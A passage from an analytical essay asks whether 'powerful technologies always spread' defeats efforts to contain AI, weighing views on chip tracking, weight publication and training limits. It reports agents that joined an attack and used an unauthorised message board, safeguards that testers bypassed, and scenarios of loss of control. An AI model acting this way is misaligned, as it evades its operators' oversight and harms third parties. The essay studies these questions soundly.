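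The objection that a technology was only delayed is harder to answer, because it applies to almost every case. Electric cars lost out in the 1900s and now make up more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide. Seat belts stalled and then spread. Korzekwa reports that geoengineering research was nearly taboo until 2006, when the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen published a paper on it, and that the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years. A restraint that one respected scientist could loosen so quickly may not last. If four of the six remaining failures in the example also spread in the end, the rate rises from 80 to 93 per cent, and a believer could justifiably say that almost every valuable technology spreads eventually.

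That answer depends on the word "eventually". When a patient is still alive at the end of a survival study, statisticians record that the patient lived for at least that long after treatment. A historian could treat technologies in the same way, recording that nuclear weapons had gone at least 81 years without reaching a small group, and that reproductive human cloning had gone at least about 30 years without becoming a practice anywhere, counting from the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996. Under this method, believers in inevitable spread could not count spread that has yet to happen as evidence, and sceptics could not call a technology permanently contained.

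Secrecy biases the sample the other way, because governments hide forbidden programmes and some technologies therefore spread further than the record shows. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after it signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. South Africa disclosed its nuclear weapons only in 1993, after it had dismantled them, so anyone who counted the nuclear states in 1985 would probably have left South Africa out. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya for years before investigators exposed his network. Nuclear weapons are hard to hide for long, since they require large plants and usually tests. A small biological laboratory or a copied computer file is much easier to hide, so for such technologies apparent restraint may only mean that nobody has found the evidence.

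People often judge whether a technology is powerful with hindsight. The effects of a technology that spread make its power obvious, whereas one that stayed in the laboratory had no chance to show what it could do. This bias helps believers in inevitable spread when they dismiss unbuilt technologies as weak. It can also help sceptics, who may take inventors' word for what an abandoned project would have achieved. For example, Maas's list includes OGAS, a Soviet plan for a national computer network that a government committee stopped. He calls it an early internet, though nobody knows whether it would have worked like one.

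### What a fair sample would need

A fair test would select technologies by what people expected of them before the outcomes were known. For example, a historian could list every technology that government planners, scientists or investors expected in 1960 to be powerful. The historian would fix in advance what counts as spread, such as use by half the world's states or by at least one private group, and how many years to allow. The count would include every listed technology, even those that turned out to be useless.

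Old forecasts list technologies chosen before anyone knew which would spread. In 1967 the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. They correctly expected businesses to use computers everywhere, but they also expected permanent bases on the Moon and the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, neither of which happened. Excavation with nuclear explosives is also on AI Impacts' list of technologies that people may have resisted. Forecasts have their own biases, because forecasters tend to name technologies that are already fashionable and well funded, and they cannot name secret ones.

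A fair sample would also have to record who tried to stop each technology, how hard, and for how long. Nobody tried to stop the telephone, so its spread is no evidence about what determined opposition can achieve. Rogers suggested pairing each success with a similar innovation that failed in the same place, and collecting data while an innovation is still spreading. He had already tried the second idea, but the agency promoting the innovation used his early results to change its methods, which altered the spread he was measuring.

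Nobody appears to have made such a count. The result would be an average over very different technologies, and people would still disagree about which of them AI resembles. Maas thinks restraint was easier in the past where a project took many years and brought no profit along the way, where a single institution controlled it, or where the public disliked it, and he finds these conditions weaker for AI. Korzekwa expects companies to capture more of the value of AI than they could of nuclear power or geoengineering. He also points out that inspectors can recognise a nuclear plant while it is being built, but may be unable to tell a data centre training an AI model from one updating a search engine.

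## What the claim must mean to count against containing AI

The argument that containment is futile starts from the premise that "powerful technologies always spread" and ends with the conclusion that "attempts to contain AI will fail". We can test it by defining its terms, checking whether the evidence supports the premises, and seeing whether the conclusion follows.

### The argument with modest premises

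Suppose that "spread" means that many people eventually use a technology in some form, and that "always" means usually. The argument then runs:

1. Useful technologies usually reach many users in the end, unless somebody makes a determined effort to stop them.
2. AI is a useful technology.
3. So AI will probably reach many users, unless somebody makes a determined effort to stop it.
4. So attempts to contain AI will fail.

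The evidence for the first line is good. Printing presses, engines and telephones fit it. Lists of such cases leave out most failures, but a failure counts against this line only if the technology was useful and nobody opposed it. The third line has already come true, since people use chatbots in almost every country. But the fourth line does not follow, because the third makes an exception for determined efforts to stop AI, and the fourth is about those efforts.

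The argument would fail even without the exception. Quarries, mines and demolition firms use explosives all over the world, and most governments license the people who buy them. Some bombers steal explosives or make their own, but people don't treat the wide use of explosives as a reason to stop licensing buyers. Similarly, billions of people could use AI while governments kept one dangerous ability from most of those who would misuse it.

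A more demanding premise is that any fixed level of AI capability eventually becomes cheap. The evidence for this is also good, because training costs keep falling and open-weight models keep matching the closed models of a few months earlier. This premise counts against trying to keep a capability from everyone forever by watching the few companies that can afford to train large models, but not against holding it back for three years while hospitals replace their old computers.

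### Premises strong enough for the conclusion

For the conclusion to follow, the premises have to mention the people whom governments want to keep the technology from, the time that safeguards take, and the controls that governments could use:

1. Any dangerous capability will reach people who would misuse it before safeguards are ready, under any feasible control.
2. Advanced AI will have dangerous capabilities.
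3. So those capabilities will reach people who would misuse them before safeguards are ready, under any feasible control.
4. So attempts to keep them from such people until safeguards are ready will fail.

This argument is valid, but its first line is false, since no terrorist group is known to have had a nuclear weapon.

Someone who wants to save the argument can drop the first line and defend the third as a claim about AI alone. That claim may be true, but the printing press and the engine would no longer be evidence for it. It would depend on facts about chips, model weights and how quickly people install software updates.

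For hacking, the events of 2026 support much of the claim, because an open model had much of Claude Mythos Preview's skill within about five months, before maintainers had fixed most of the flaws they knew about. The evidence for biology is much weaker.

Neither case tests whether powerful technologies spread "under any feasible control". In 2026 the main controls were one company's choice of customers and American rules on chip exports. Moonshot AI and Z.ai remained free to publish their models' weights. The five months therefore show how quickly hacking skill spreads under fairly weak controls.

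"Feasible" can mean physically possible, affordable, or acceptable to the politicians now in office. A forecaster may reasonably use the last meaning. But if someone tells a legislator that no feasible control will work because legislators will never pass a strict one, they are repeating the idle argument by using a prediction of the legislator's vote as a reason to vote that way. What politicians accept also changes. The United States used to let airline passengers board without a search, but after a wave of hijackings it began screening all of them in 1973.

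| What "AI will spread" means | Evidence | What follows for containment |
|---|---|---|
| Many people will use AI in some form | Very good; it has happened | Nothing against licences or limits on dangerous uses |
| Any fixed level of capability will become cheap | Good | Controls on training alone will not keep it from everyone forever |
| Everyone will be able to match the best systems | Poor; a few companies in two countries lead | Little; export controls may still preserve a lead |
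| Dangerous capabilities will reach people who would misuse them before safeguards are ready, under the controls of 2026 | Fairly good for hacking, poor for biology | Governments need stronger controls, faster safeguards or both |
| The same, under any feasible control | None that is direct, because nobody has tried strong controls | Restricting such capabilities to gain time is futile |

### Five aims called containment

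The argument's conclusion is also ambiguous, because people use "containment" for at least five aims: preventing a technology permanently, delaying it, restricting who has it, shutting it down, and limiting what an AI system may do. A technology's spread affects each aim differently.

Permanent prevention fails as soon as the technology exists anywhere. Whether delay succeeds depends on how fast the technology spreads, and whether restriction succeeds depends on who gets it. A government that wants to keep a pathogen-design tool from terrorists has not failed just because forty national laboratories have it.

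Shutting a technology down becomes harder with every additional holder, and software may be too hard to shut down even with one. South Africa dismantled its nuclear bombs and then let inspectors check. But Peter Barnett of MIRI (not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize) explains in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a developer that deletes a model cannot prove it kept no copy. Training normally creates many copies on different chips, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

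Suleyman's emphasis has moved towards the last of the five aims. In January 2026 he defined containment as the ability to set boundaries on an AI system and restrict its agency, according to NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO*. He argued that alignment without enforceable limits amounts to asking nicely. By September he described containment as giving systems less autonomy, choosing which tools they can use, and keeping them inside their intended environment, according to the Italian site TecnoAndroid. Xataka's *No queremos que estas cosas operen de forma autónoma*, a Spanish report on one of his interviews, adds that such limits should hold even when a system follows its instructions correctly. For example, a company might let an AI agent prepare payments but never send them, however reliable the agent had been.

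That month Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that the code describes them as "subordinate, aligned, and contained" and that, under the code, a model should fail a task rather than break a rule to finish it. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) adds that the models must communicate in ways people can understand.

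Even a company that shares its system with nobody can fail to impose such limits. In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of agents it was running itself. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face during a test, and about 1,200 used an unauthorised message board to exchange messages and files. Spread matters to this aim only indirectly, because each new holder is another operator who has to impose the limits, and someone with a downloaded model can leave them out.

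### The sceptics' case from AI itself

The best case against trying to contain AI relies little on history. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make it in a Knight First Amendment Institute essay replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justify extraordinary government measures.

Kapoor and Narayanan note that slowing the spread of nuclear weapons took an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Those controls could target uranium, and Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent in AI. They estimate that publicly available systems trail the best ones by "at most a few months".

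Governments then face a choice. They can accept that controls will gain only a few months, and make it their urgent task to help society withstand attacks. Or they can try to gain much more time, which would require licensing what developers may release, to restrict open-weight models and even access to capable models through companies' services. They would have to keep tightening these rules as capabilities advanced, whereas the nuclear controls, once built, did not need rebuilding every few years. And if governments had relied on controls alone, one discovery that made training much cheaper could leave society unprepared for the new capability.

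Kapoor and Narayanan also object to the kind of power such rules involve. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, for example, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version Congress eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped with a crime. This also shows that a government can choose something between a complete ban and no rule.

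Their evidence that society can adapt comes mostly from software. Programmers have long had automatic tools that find flaws far faster than people can, including fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. Anyone can download these tools, but they are now used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do. *You Can't Export-Control the Future*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, reaches a similar conclusion, describing AI as "less like uranium and more like malware". It recommends protecting and monitoring the services through which people use AI, and warns that controls can end up shielding established companies from competition.

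This argument is mainly about whether the benefits of containment outweigh its drawbacks, and it does not show that containment is futile. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that early testing of new models could give defenders more time and that restricted access may help in the short run. Someone could accept their account of the gap and still want a four-month delay, if that were enough time to protect the power grid.

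The gap between the best systems and those that anyone can download is also partly a result of policy. It is short because companies, most of them Chinese, publish the weights of very capable models, and it would grow if they stopped. The US government cannot order the Chinese companies to stop, so the gap may be close to fixed for Washington acting alone, but Washington and Beijing together could change it.

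Resilience faces much the same political obstacle as controls. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government's record on resilience has been underwhelming, because it requires new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies. The slow repairs under Project Glasswing suggest that even companies and volunteers may take months to fix flaws they know about. If politicians' reluctance is a reason to think controls will fail, it must count against resilience too.

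### Keeping AI from terrorists while rivals have it

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose much stronger controls in *Superintelligence Strategy*, but with a narrower aim. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then led the data company Scale AI. They want to keep the most dangerous AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states, but do not expect to keep it from China. They argue that protecting a company's secrets against a superpower would take years and would drive away the Chinese nationals who make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies.

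They argue that a technology should spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and that governments should limit it if it helps attackers more and the harm could grow into a catastrophe. They would restrict AI that can help engineer viruses, because a new virus spreads faster than anyone can develop a vaccine, and AI that can attack power and water systems, where operators may leave software unrepaired for years. They thought that frequently updated programs such as the Chrome browser were more resilient. But in 2026 GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates, so frequent updating may protect people less than they supposed.

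Their plan has three parts:

- Governments would track advanced AI chips much as they track uranium, with a licence for each sale and inspectors to check where the chips are. A chip could also estimate its own location from the time signals take to reach it, and switch itself off if somebody had smuggled it abroad.
- Companies would guard model weights well enough to stop terrorists and employees who want to leak them.
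- Models would refuse dangerous requests, and companies would check customers' identities, so that a known virologist could get help that an anonymous account could not.

Controls on chips do little once somebody has published a model's weights. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this and call for an international agreement not to publish the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

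The plan allows rival superpowers to have advanced AI, so evidence that China is catching up does not refute it. But the plan would fail if a company in one of those countries published the weights of an advanced model, so it needs the Chinese government to want the same restriction. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that rivals have often cooperated against shared dangers. After the Soviet Union collapsed, for example, the United States paid to help Russia secure its nuclear and chemical materials. The comparison is imperfect because publishing weights brings an AI company users and prestige, while Russian companies had no similar commercial reason to give away plutonium.

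Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were released to the public in 2026 with safeguards that testers easily bypassed, which is not encouraging for containing AI. Both cases concern hacking, but governments may act differently over a model that could help cause a deliberate epidemic, because they have feared such epidemics for much longer than they have feared AI hackers.

### How governments could lose the choice

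Peter Barnett asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI if they later decide they must. The regime he describes would ban training runs above a certain amount of computing power. Governments would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips as factories make them, restrict research that would weaken the limit, and let other countries check their compliance. People could keep using existing models.

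Barnett would control the training of AI models because training is much easier to control than use. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. If somebody trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, or help build one that could, governments would have to watch even small groups of chips. He therefore thinks it far easier never to train such a model than to contain it afterwards.

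He lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder, and judges how easily governments could reverse each of them.

| Could governments reverse it? | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient training methods; new ways of building or running models; creating a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing a model that can keep itself running and copy itself |
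| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of chip production; training spread across many small sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; a world with more AI powers |
| Reversible | Ways to cheat the monitoring; companies' political influence; states' refusal to admit inspectors; weak enforcement |

More efficient training would gradually weaken a limit on computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today and these gains continue, even for small training runs, 100 chips would be enough after about 6.3 years at the slower rate or 1.7 years at the faster one. A limit on chips alone might therefore last only a few years, which is why he also wants limits on research. One way to enforce those, he suggests, is to track AI researchers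 and interview them regularly about their work. He thinks this may be manageable because so few people can advance the leading systems.

Kapoor and Narayanan worry about this sort of escalation. They and Barnett largely agree that training gets cheaper, weights are easy to copy, and controls have to become more intrusive to keep working. They disagree about when a government should act on a harm that has not happened. Kapoor and Narayanan want a high bar for doing so. Barnett replies that nobody can see the point of no return in advance, so a government that waits for clear evidence may get it too late. Which of them is right depends largely on how likely a catastrophe is, which we cannot learn from the history of presses and engines.

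The measures he recommends taking now would cost much less than the full regime. Governments would locate AI chips, encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips, keep chip-making concentrated in a few places, require AI companies to report what their models can do, and start talks between the United States and China. He cites the START treaties, which let the Americans and Soviets monitor each other's nuclear sites, as a precedent for inspections between rivals. His employer wants development halted, and his ratings are untested judgements.

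If he is right, whether a control is futile depends on the date. At the start of August 2026, it was still possible to keep GLM-5.3's hacking skill out of general circulation. A month later this was no longer possible, because the weights were probably public. A historical law that applies equally to every technology cannot account for this difference.

### Loss of control can start with one developer

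Misuse happens only if a capability reaches someone who wants to do harm. But loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it, could begin at the company that built the system. Hendrycks and colleagues describe three ways it might happen. People could hand over more and more decisions to AI because their competitors do, until they could not take them back. One person could deliberately release a capable system without safeguards. Or a developer could let AI systems design their own successors faster than anyone could supervise, for example by running 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working a hundred times as fast as a person.

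Limiting the technology to a few developers lowers this risk but cannot remove it. If each developer had an independent 5 per cent chance of losing control, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 40 per cent with ten developers and 5 per cent with one. Rivalry could raise each figure. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk above 10 per cent rather than fall behind.

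Adaptation buffers don't help when the danger starts with the developer, because there is no lag. Safeguards have to be ready before anyone builds the system. Restricting access after training may stop thieves and criminals, but only delaying the system's construction or effectively limiting what it can do would reduce the danger from the system itself. In CBS News' *AI doesn't have rights or feelings*, Suleyman calls controlling something more capable than all of humanity a greater challenge than any people have faced before.

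For this danger, containment would be futile if somebody were certain to build the system. The evidence for that is simultaneous invention and competition between states. The wide spread of engines or phones after their invention is weak evidence for it. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that a voluntary pause would fail, because armed forces want the very capabilities that are dangerous and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

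Yet Hendrycks and colleagues also think that rivalry could hold superintelligence back. A state that feared a rival's project would sabotage it, first by spying and secretly interfering with training, then perhaps with open cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. Knowing this, states might not try to build superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It is a prediction about how governments would behave, and a frightening one, since an attack on a data centre could start a war. But if it is even partly right, competition can slow the development of superintelligence as well as speed it up.

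Agreement between companies is no more certain. *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether a pause would stop certain work or only slow it, and who would monitor it, and that AI executives worry about antitrust law. Suleyman told Herrera that coordination meant companies telling responsible outsiders how capable their models are, and that companies had yet to find a neutral body to check this. These obstacles are real, but they are common in reaching any agreement, and governments have overcome similar ones before.

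### From "someone will build it" to "so we should"

Even if somebody will certainly build a dangerous system, it does not follow that a particular company should. That conclusion also needs a premise about values. If a cyclist leaves an unlocked bicycle outside a busy station overnight, somebody will probably steal it, but that does not entitle a passer-by to take it. The passer-by might be justified in moving it somewhere safe for the owner, but that would depend on what they intend to do with it and how that compares with what a thief would do.

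Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize add the premise that the benefits of full automation will probably far exceed its harms. Their argument depends mostly on this premise, because if it is true, there is a reason to automate whether or not automation is inevitable. If the harms are greater, inevitability is a reason to slow down, since an unavoidable bad event is usually better later than sooner.

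Another possible premise is that a careful company would build a safer system than its rivals. This could be a good reason, but only if the careful company builds its system first, does not speed up its rivals by competing with them, and stays careful under pressure. Every company in a race can believe that it is more careful than its rivals, even though this cannot be true of all of them.

A third premise is that nobody does wrong by taking part in something that would happen without them. Many people reject this. The World Medical Association forbids doctors to take part in torture, and it makes no exception when the prisoner will suffer just as much if the doctor refuses. Someone who judges actions only by their results may accept the premise, but then has to show that taking part changes nothing.

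Suleyman accepts that technology spreads by default but does not treat this as a reason against containing AI. He told Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it", according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). One can consistently expect others to do something and decline to do it oneself. It is unclear whether Microsoft would hold to Suleyman's position if a competitor went ahead, since no public case has yet tested it.

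A refusal to build a technology can also make its spread less certain. A printer who quit in 1480 would have changed nothing, because hundreds of others could have taken the same orders. But only a few companies in two countries can train a leading AI model. If one or two stopped, the rest would have fewer rivals to fear and a government would have fewer companies to persuade.
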